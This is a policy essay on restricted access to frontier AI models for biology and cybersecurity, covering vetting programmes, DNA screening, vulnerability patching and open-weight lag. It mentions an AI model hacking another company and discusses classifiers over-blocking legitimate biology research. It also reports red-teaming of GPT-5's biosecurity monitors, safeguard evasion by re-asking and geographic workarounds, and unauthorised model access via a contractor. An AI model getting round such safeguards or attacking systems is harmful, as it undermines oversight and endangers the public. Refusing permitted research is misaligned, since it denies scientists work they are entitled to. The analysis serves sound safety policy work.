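OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow these rules and added two monitors. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides which group the answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. To test the safeguards, 19 people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours trying to get around them and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for making a bioweapon, and that the second monitor would have blocked all three.

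OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, so scientists working alone cannot apply. Institutions apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers the intended use, the institution's security and its biosafety controls (the practices that stop dangerous organisms from infecting staff or escaping).

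### GPT-Rosalind and the newer programmes

On 16 April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for biology and drug discovery. It was initially open only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the first customers. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI had extended the preview to eligible organisations worldwide by June. The full release followed on 11 September.

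OpenAI trained the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, not to refuse advanced biology, though it still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone build a weapon. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also chose not to run monitors that block answers in real time. Instead, it looks for misuse afterwards and can restrict or end a customer's access. On GPT-5, such a monitor was the last barrier against the three useful jailbreaks. If an employee of an approved drug company gets around GPT-Rosalind's refusals, OpenAI may find out only after the employee has the answer. It therefore relies heavily on its customers, which must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders.

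The model's lack of monitors is less alarming because OpenAI did not specifically train it on virology. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on practical laboratory work (63.2% to 55.8%) but lower on solving problems in virus experiments.

Organisations that don't need the specialised model can apply to use OpenAI's general models for biology. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who oversees access. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access.

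*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 29 May that OpenAI would sponsor vetted developers of pandemic defences and open GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness* lists the kinds of teams that can apply, and OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers them free API access to the model.

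| Programme | Who may apply | What OpenAI looks at | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security, intended use | Detailed dual-use answers from general models |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing research with a clear public benefit | Purpose, safety oversight, secure access, business checks | A specialised model trained not to refuse advanced biology |
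| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, fit with the institution's mission | General models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and smaller teams | Defensive purpose and public benefit | Free API use of GPT-Rosalind |

### How Anthropic handles exemptions

Anthropic began by exempting some users, case by case, from the classifiers that restrict a model's output. Its staff first examined each organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies.

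Anthropic took a much stricter approach with Fable 5 in June 2026 and blocked almost all biology requests. When a classifier flags a request as restricted, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not get elsewhere. It chose to release the model for other work and accept many false alarms in biology rather than wait for a more precise classifier.

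On 7 August Anthropic introduced a classifier with narrower rules. Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results or help a doctor with clinical questions, but Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company said the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the classifiers might qualify for an exemption. On 27 August, it confirmed in *Expanding support for scientists* that most biologists and chemists would have to stay on its Opus models for the time being. It was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had just enrolled the first participants. In September, Anthropic still expected to open enrolment "soon".

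The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program lets life science professionals use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers who want the model's advanced biological abilities to the program. Security teams had been using Mythos models since April, so biologists waited months longer for a comparable route.

A scientist at a legitimate laboratory can still be a risk. Tom's Guide reports that the researchers Anthropic cut off over possible bioweapons work had evaded its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Proof of affiliation would not have settled whether to trust them. American intelligence agencies also believe that several states probably run biological or chemical weapons programmes, and a state can supply a laboratory, qualified staff and a biosafety officer. Institutional checks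 work best against amateurs, who have none of these, and are less effective against the other danger in OpenAI's threat model, an expert who uses AI to work faster.

### A proposal for biological design tools

Scientists also use specialised models that design proteins or DNA, many of them built by university groups with no department for vetting customers. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) adapts banks' know-your-customer practice to these tools. It combines user checks with two further layers and makes research institutions accountable for how their scientists use them.

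Suppose a university vouches for a laboratory that studies plant enzymes. When the laboratory designs a protein, software compares its sequence with those of known proteins, because proteins with similar sequences often do similar things. The software also estimates what the new protein would do. A match with a toxin would prompt a closer look. The last layer of screening looks for patterns over time, such as the plant laboratory designing one variant after another of a protein from a human virus. According to the proposal, institutions could start now, without new laws.

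Comparing sequences may miss a protein that a design tool has made to work like a known toxin but with a quite different sequence. This makes the checks on users and their behaviour more important. All three layers also require the developer to host the tool, but universities often publish theirs for anyone to download.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank, also proposes managed access. Another approach is to restrict the data that models are trained on. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used in training. A model trained without such data would be safer to publish, but if it lacked data on dangerous viruses, it would also be less useful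 for designing vaccines against them.

### A second check when someone orders DNA

To turn a digital design into a protein or a virus, a laboratory needs the DNA, which it can order from a company that makes DNA to specification. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If they find a match, they check who the customer is, whether the institution exists and why it needs the sequence, and they can refuse the order.

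This adds a check that the AI developer doesn't control. It comes later, when the DNA company can see exactly what the customer wants to make, and it applies even if the customer used an open-weight model or no AI at all. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI developer turns away 90% of malicious applicants and the DNA company turns away 80%. If the two checks fail independently, only 2% of them get past both. But a front company with convincing documents may well fool both, and in the worst case everyone who passes the first check also passes the second, so 10% get past both.

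An attacker can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen, buy a machine that makes DNA, or obtain a natural pathogen. A capable model could also help disguise a DNA order. OpenAI's ban on helping people evade DNA screening matters because, without it, someone who got past the AI developer's vetting could use the model to get past the DNA company's screening.

### Patching software and defending against disease

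Giving defenders a model first makes most sense when they can quickly turn a discovery into protection, as software makers often can. Once Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos found, it could send the same update to every user at almost no extra cost.

A vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then someone has to give each person a dose. OpenAI puts the average time from identifying a drug's biological target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Vaccine development can be much faster in an emergency. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but much of the world waited far longer for doses. Stockpiles also take time to build, and new detection networks need equipment and trained staff in many places.

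AI speeds up only part of drug development. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and early research takes two of them, a model that halves the early research brings the total down to 11 years. OpenAI argues that early improvements are worth more than the time they save, because scientists who pick better targets also run better experiments. That could matter a great deal if it means fewer failed trials. According to Axios, as of April 2026 no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had completed phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval.

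Defenders also learn less from finding a biological danger than from finding a software flaw. A report of a software flaw shows the maintainers which code to correct, but knowing how to make a virus more contagious doesn't provide a treatment.

A month of early access usually provides less protection in biology than in cybersecurity. In three months, software defenders can find and fix many vulnerabilities and distribute the patches, though patches can be slow to reach places such as hospitals. After the same three months, a vaccine team may have only a promising candidate that doesn't yet protect anyone.

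DNA screening is the best counterexample I have found. Blockchain News reports that Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants in Rosalind Biodefense, is using GPT-Rosalind to improve the systems that catch malicious DNA orders. Once the company has a better screening program, DNA suppliers could install it like any other update, and the protection could spread in weeks without a clinical trial.

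The software would still cover only suppliers that install it, and only attacks that depend on ordered DNA. I would want to know how many disguised orders it catches and how many harmless ones it stops. But the example shows that early access can bring benefits quickly when the defence is software. Some of the other work Rosalind Biodefense supports, such as epidemic modelling, may benefit in the same way, although a forecast protects people only if health authorities act on it.

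OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* calls for societies to detect threats sooner and develop countermeasures faster. Early access for defenders can help with both, but the slower defences need restrictions that last for years. A developer can keep its own model restricted for that long, but it can't stop others from releasing an equivalent.

### What the blocks cost researchers

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some scientists doing beneficial work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has quantified how much research is lost, and the figures they give measure something narrower.

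OpenAI tested the second GPT-5 monitor on cases chosen to be hard, including borderline biology questions and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, and about 35% of the answers it flagged were false alarms. The false-alarm rate for ordinary scientists could be quite different, because their questions are not chosen this way. The test also counts a block on dual-use vaccine research as correct, so the 35% leaves out some of the legitimate work that the monitor stops.

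In Anthropic's own tests, its August update reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. But Anthropic did not say what share of all biology requests were passed on, and many of the improvements helped patients, students and doctors rather than researchers. At launch, Anthropic had said that Fable's classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. That figure covers all users and also includes chemistry and cybersecurity, so it could stay low even if a virologist were blocked in every session.

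A useful study would measure how long research projects take and how many scientists abandon them. Anthropic could run such a study as it admits laboratories to its new programme, by comparing laboratories it approves early with similar ones still waiting.

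## How long a defender's head start lasts

Giving defenders a model first works only if they can find enough serious flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers have an equivalent model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". When Anthropic announced the project in April 2026, it said that defending the world's software might take years, but that AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

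### How quickly maintainers fix the flaws

At the time of the April announcement, maintainers had fully patched under 1% of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found. In October, Punto Informatico reported 9,300 patches, about 7% of the roughly 134,500 flaws in Anthropic's totals from that month. But most of those flaws were in the code of 33 Glasswing partners, and it is unclear how many of these partners also counted their patches. The April figure covered flaws from Anthropic's own searches, so the two percentages are for different groups of flaws and can't be used to measure how fast repair improved.

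Anthropic's dashboard of open-source flaws allows a fairer comparison. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gives the dashboard's numbers of reports and patches for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
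| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the possible flaws remain unfixed because Anthropic hasn't yet told the maintainers about them. By November its outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a review. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. In October the company said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

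VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and calls this a "staggering failure". The ledger probably lists fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629 because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, including those not yet reported to maintainers.

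VulnCheck is right, though, that the backlog is growing. According to the dashboard, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week between May and November, while maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 remaining reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, since some reports are mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

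In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that have been patched, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

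Anthropic has tried to make up for its shortage of reviewers by having maintainers do more of the checking. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which lets them request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. By 2 November it had lowered its count of these reports to 3,225, mainly because many duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

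Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them by early November and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Six were real but of low severity, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Stenberg therefore had to investigate 25 reports to find six minor flaws, though the error rate may differ for other projects.

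Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending a project many reports. A slower pace is easier on volunteers, but it leaves more flaws unfixed when attackers catch up. More money for repair could help with both problems, and in August Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

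Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. The same head start is therefore worth more to a large software company than to a volunteer project, even if both have the same model.

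### From a patch to a protected machine

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched on its dashboard once maintainers have released a fix, but cautions that users may not have installed it. Neither Anthropic nor its partners appear to have published installation rates for the Glasswing patches. The nearest available figure is from the ratings company Moody's, which found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Attackers are known to use those flaws, so organisations have more reason to hurry than they do with most Glasswing patches.

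The wait can be dangerous because attackers can work back from a patch to the flaw. Suppose a maintainer adds one line that makes a program reject messages whose starting number is too low. An attacker who sees the new line can send such a message to an unpatched copy of the program, watch what breaks and try to turn the fault into an exploit. With open-source software, the changed line is public and may come with a note explaining it. With commercial software, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs from before and after the patch, which takes more skill, though AI models can help.

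Anthropic follows the industry custom of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of the flaw. This gives users time to update, but the patch itself is public during the wait. If installation takes three months, the details come out about halfway through.

This creates a problem for organisations that patch slowly, such as the rural hospital in the earlier example. Attackers can't use a flaw in the hospital's software that nobody knows about. Once a Glasswing partner finds and fixes the flaw, attackers can learn about it from the patch, and the hospital may be in more danger than before for a few months. The fix is still worthwhile if they would soon have found the flaw anyway, so the case for a rapid search depends partly on how soon attackers get an equivalent model.

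### How soon attackers catch up

Attackers who can't get past a developer's checks can wait for open-weight models to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that two of the best ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws and breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

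The models also attempted a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models at cyber tasks even then, so the 4-to-7-month range understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. AISI puts less weight on the simulations because it has fewer of them.

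Neither refusals nor cost would have held back an attacker much. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation. The July results compare open models with Opus 4.6 and 4.5, and Opus 4.6 almost never managed to write a Firefox exploit in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and open models might need longer to match them.

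A newer test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation supports this caution. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better at attack tasks than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model couldn't complete the hardest stages of exploit writing, though its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits. Moonshot had planned to publish the model's parameters at the end of July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a lag of seven months is still possible.

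In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one rival was already close, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos. But a rival's model ends the head start only if attackers can use it. A rival that vets its customers and blocks dangerous requests may preserve much of the head start, but publishing an equivalent model would end it for all defenders.

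Attackers also catch up at different times. A well-funded state may build its own model before a comparable open one appears, and the unauthorised group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor had access from the first day. The head start lasts longest against criminals who have to wait for an open-weight release.

### A head-start calculation

In a simple model, defenders find 1,000 flaws on day 0 and fix half of the remaining ones every 90 days. The number left after *t* days is 1,000 × 0.5^(*t*/90), so 397 remain after 120 days (about four months) and 198 after 210 days (about seven months).

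The table shows how many flaws are still open on a typical machine when attackers get an equivalent model. Its figures also account for slower repair and a 90-day wait before users install each fix.

| Repair and installation | 120 days | 210 days | 360 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half fixed every 90 days, installed at once | 397 | 198 | 63 |
| Half fixed every 180 days, installed at once | 630 | 445 | 250 |
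| Half fixed every 90 days, installed 90 days later | 794 | 397 | 125 |
| Half fixed every 180 days, installed 90 days later | 891 | 630 | 354 |

A 90-day wait for installation uses up 90 days of the head start, so a seven-month head start protects the machine only as well as a four-month one with instant installation. Repairing flaws at half the speed has the same effect as halving the head start. With both the wait and the slower repair, 630 of the 1,000 flaws are still open after seven months.

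Published patches make the third row more worrying. After 120 days, half of its 794 open flaws have no patch, and the other half have one that the machine's owner hasn't installed. Attackers can work out the second group from the patches, so they don't need a model as good at finding flaws as the defenders' model, though they still have to write the exploits.

Open-source repair seems to be even slower than the 180-day assumption. If all 629 patches on the dashboard were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed 39% of those flaws by 2 November, 164 days later. Fixing half of the remaining flaws every 90 days would have brought that to about 72%. The 39% fits a rate of half about every 225 days, and the true rate is probably slower because some of the patches must be for newer reports. However, mistaken reports need no fix, so counting them makes repair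 look slower than it is.

The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but sensible maintainers fix the worst first. Attackers with an equivalent model also have to find the remaining flaws, and they may miss some. But the count of 1,000 excludes flaws that the defenders missed and any that programmers have added since. An attacker may also need only one flaw on the right machine.

Each extra month of restricted access helps less than the one before. In the first row, maintainers fix 206 flaws in the first 30 days but only 52 in the seventh month. After that, installing existing fixes may protect more machines than restricting the model for another month.

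### Adaptation buffers

Even if attackers will eventually catch up, restrictions can give everyone else time to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for governments and companies to track advanced chips, guard models' parameters and build in safeguards. She reads it as an attempt to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people indefinitely.

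Toner accepts that terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, but she thinks trying to keep it from them permanently would fail. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. An attack on a power grid requires a certain level of skill, whether or not better models exist, and more people can reach that level each year. To stop all of them, a government would have to watch more and more people and computers.

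The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. It compares the situation with AI to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for adaptation, arguing that limits on how AI spreads become less feasible as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses.

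Toner therefore supports limited delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents lag behind. She counts the buffer from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, so better forecasting also lengthens it. A hospital that heard the warnings in 2025 could have required a second login check without waiting for Mythos. She also suggests training the people who run infrastructure, building the best models into defensive products and planning how to recover from major attacks.

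The most serious objection is that the buffer may be too short. AISI measured a gap of months, while Ee and Kraprayoon expect that training enough skilled security staff could take years. The mismatch is worse in biology, where developing vaccines and building stockpiles takes years and one successful attack could kill very many people. Someone who favours permanent denial could reasonably argue that partial preparation isn't enough. Toner concedes that adaptation may be too slow or too difficult, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

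This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't make permanent denial any more achievable. Nobody can recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded, however long hospitals need to prepare. The objection does support longer delays for abilities that are slow to defend against, and starting the slow work before a dangerous model exists. It also means developers shouldn't treat a restricted release as a success unless defenders are using the time.

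### Whether early access has reduced attacks

No published data appear to show that early access has led to fewer or less damaging attacks. VulnCheck tracked 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites.

VulnCheck treats this low number as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. A supporter of Glasswing could instead say that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The number fits either explanation. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws in any case, and some attacks go unnoticed.

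Mosk's study of the Glasswing companies, described earlier, has a better comparison group, but it found no change in the number of exploited flaws. The successes at CERT Polska and one of Glasswing's partner banks show that the models can help defenders stop an attack, but they don't show whether attacks became less common overall.

The best opportunity to measure the head start may come when someone publishes an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview. Researchers could then compare attacks on software that defenders had searched early for vulnerabilities with attacks on similar software that they hadn't. They would need to know which machines had the patches installed and how much each attack cost the victim. Insurers may hold some of this information, and software makers that deliver automatic updates can often see which version their customers are running.

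## Promises of AI for everyone, compared with who gets what

Some companies give vetted defenders access to powerful AI abilities before everyone else. Some of these companies have also promised to bring AI to everyone.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can, "benefits all of humanity". A company could do that without letting everyone use its models, for example by using them to develop a vaccine. But OpenAI also promised broad access when it expanded Trusted Access for Cyber on 14 April 2026. It listed "democratized access" among its principles, and said it wanted to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse" and to choose between applicants by objective criteria such as identity checks. It said it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide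 who gets to defend themselves".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made broader promises. On 26 April, he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that the company's goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". On 8 June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist went further in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which sets out a plan to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" to use "in whatever way they choose".

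In April, Altman also wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence came in. He could imagine periods when it would have to limit what users can do in return for more resilience. By August he sounded less willing to make that trade. SiliconANGLE reported him criticising people so nervous about AI that they would trade "a lot of liberty for safety".

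Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar promise on 30 July 2025. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company wanted to bring superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "to everyone", but would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reports that he published an essay on 10 August 2026 saying he wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed", and that Meta released a new model alongside it.

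A company that promises AI for everyone may be promising some AI, such as a free chatbot; its best model; or every capability, including writing exploits and designing viruses. These three promises are easy to confuse. Neither Altman nor Zuckerberg made the third without qualification, though the phrase "in whatever way they choose" comes close.

### What five users can do

The table combines OpenAI's rules of 30 November 2026 with Anthropic's of 2 December. The details of free ChatGPT are from August. Anthropic did not make the promises above, but its tiers are a useful comparison.

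| User | General use | Additional security work |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous free user | ChatGPT in supported countries, one unsaved conversation at a time | None |
| Paying user who has shown no ID | Larger models, depending on the plan | None |
| Verified individual with approval for security work | The same | OpenAI: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models. Anthropic: Defense Access, including Mythos |
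| Verified company with approval for advanced work | Company plans | OpenAI: specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models. Anthropic: exploit writing through Red Team Access |
| Organisation approved by Anthropic and the US government | Company plans | Authorised attack tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Verification alone is not enough for the last three rows. OpenAI warns individuals that passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. Someone who passes the check but is not approved gets the same answers to security questions as someone who has only paid. OpenAI also says that a commercial agreement does not guarantee a company access.

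The promise of some AI for everyone is mostly being kept. OpenAI lets people in supported countries use ChatGPT without an account, though it asks some to log in, depending on their location or network. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists web search, file analysis and image creation among the free features. In August, OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, with the slogan "Access shapes opportunity", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. People in unsupported countries or without a usable internet connection still have no access.

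OpenAI does not give everyone its best model, mainly because of money. Engadget's *ChatGPT* reported in August that free users got Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, while Terra and Sol required a subscription or payment through the API. Larger models cost more to run, so OpenAI would probably charge for them even if nobody could misuse them. People may also lack a way to pay. OpenAI began accepting MoMo, a Vietnamese mobile payment service, for subscriptions in October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. This may help a student in Hanoi without a bank card more than any change to the identity rules would.

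Nobody in the table gets every capability. Even the organisations in the last row may not use Claude for extortion or large-scale data destruction.

### Who gets to defend themselves

OpenAI decides who gets access, despite its statement about not deciding centrally who may defend themselves. It considers whether applicants are who they claim to be and how risky they are, but also their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", on which two equally honest applicants can score very differently. For example, a browser maker protects hundreds of millions of people, while a hobbyist may protect a few hundred. Favouring the browser maker is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, and IAPS recommended something similar in 2025, but it means that OpenAI ranks defenders by importance.

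Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are, although OpenAI says a few may have access as an exception. On 21 November, OpenAI said it was working on reducing GPT-6 Astra's refusals for Blue customers. Nine days later, it offered this only to Blue users in organisations that also had Red approval, so a researcher working alone still got Astra with its standard safeguards.

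OpenAI could answer that it restricts attack techniques rather than defence. Anyone can ask its general models to review code and suggest patches. This is a good answer for a developer checking their own program for mistakes, but less convincing for a maintainer who needs a working exploit to tell whether a flaw is dangerous, because Blue access made almost no difference to such requests in OpenAI's own tests.

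### Narrow gates and broad release

OpenAI argues that strict controls on a few capabilities let it release everything else widely. In April it wrote that broad access to general models can coexist with tighter controls on riskier capabilities. In an action plan the same month, it said that more powerful or permissive capabilities should require stronger vetting. For example, if a model can both teach algebra and break into a bank's systems, and the developer can separate the two abilities, children can use it to learn algebra before banks are secure.

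Anthropic followed this approach when it released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

The safeguards on Fable 5 made its public release possible. Anthropic could have released it with the same safeguards and given Mythos 5 to nobody, which is roughly what it did in biology for most of the summer. Giving vetted professionals access to Mythos 5 reduces the harm that the safeguards do to them. This also helps the public indirectly, because a developer with no other way to serve penetration testers would come under pressure to loosen the safeguards for everyone.

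People who accept this argument can still disagree about how restricted access should be. In April, when Anthropic was sharing Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations, OpenAI argued that developers should not limit such models to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, but in the same interview he said that "very dangerous models" would need a different kind of release, according to index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear based*. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos, so the two companies' practices are now closer than Altman's criticism would suggest.

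### Large companies and small maintainers

Critics say access restrictions favour organisations that are already powerful. Jaya Baloo of Aisle argues that the restrictions hurt defenders who are short of time, staff and money. Chatham House worries about countries shut out of the best cyber models. Zuckerberg objects more broadly, calling it "inherently problematic" to think that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

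The work needed to get access is one source of unfairness. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a form, a business check by Persona, a review of eligibility and then the configuration of each workspace or project. Red customers must also set up single sign-on, and GPT-6 Cyber normally works only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. If all this took 80 hours (an invented figure), it would use about 0.7% of the annual working time of a six-person testing firm, but about 0.02% of that of a bank's 200 security staff. The small firm would spend a share of its time more than 30 times as large to meet the same rules.

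By 3 September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. Anthropic had estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even 200,000 would be a hundred times the number OpenAI had approved.

OpenAI responds that it is trying to reach smaller defenders. It cites its $1 billion commitment and more than 35 products and services that its partners announced in September, which a small utility can use without applying for Daybreak. But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns non-profits and maintainers that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. OpenAI also started in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

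A stronger argument for gates is that small maintainers could lose the most without them. A bank can install a patch quickly and has staff watching for intruders. A volunteer with a full-time job may take months to fix a flaw, and meanwhile every attacker would have a model that can exploit it. This is a strong reason to restrict exploit writing in general, but it doesn't justify denying an honest maintainer access, and it no longer applies once attackers have an equivalent open-weight model.

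Zuckerberg's worry about concentration is harder to answer because gates do give companies power over their customers. Altman shares the worry, at least in principle. He wrote in April that decentralised power would be much better than control by a handful of companies. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer choose who uses it, but it also can't stop a user who attacks a hospital. Neither openness nor gates solve the problem of a developer's own model hacking another company. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that one of Meta's models had done this days before the essay appeared.

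### Gates that open later

Helen Toner's argument for adaptation buffers supports delaying access for a limited time so that people can prepare, but not denying it permanently. Altman's promise to relax constraints with more evidence also suggests that restrictions should be temporary. A maintainer who waits six months for access while software companies fix the worst flaws loses something, but may be safer as a result.

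Anthropic's record on access is encouraging. It restricted the first Mythos model to a small group, and six months later it let individual maintainers apply for Mythos models.

Customers could always be a generation behind even if each restriction is temporary, because developers keep releasing better models and restricting access to them. In late November, a Blue customer got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. If OpenAI lifts the restrictions on those two next year, it may by then have a GPT-7 with the same restrictions.

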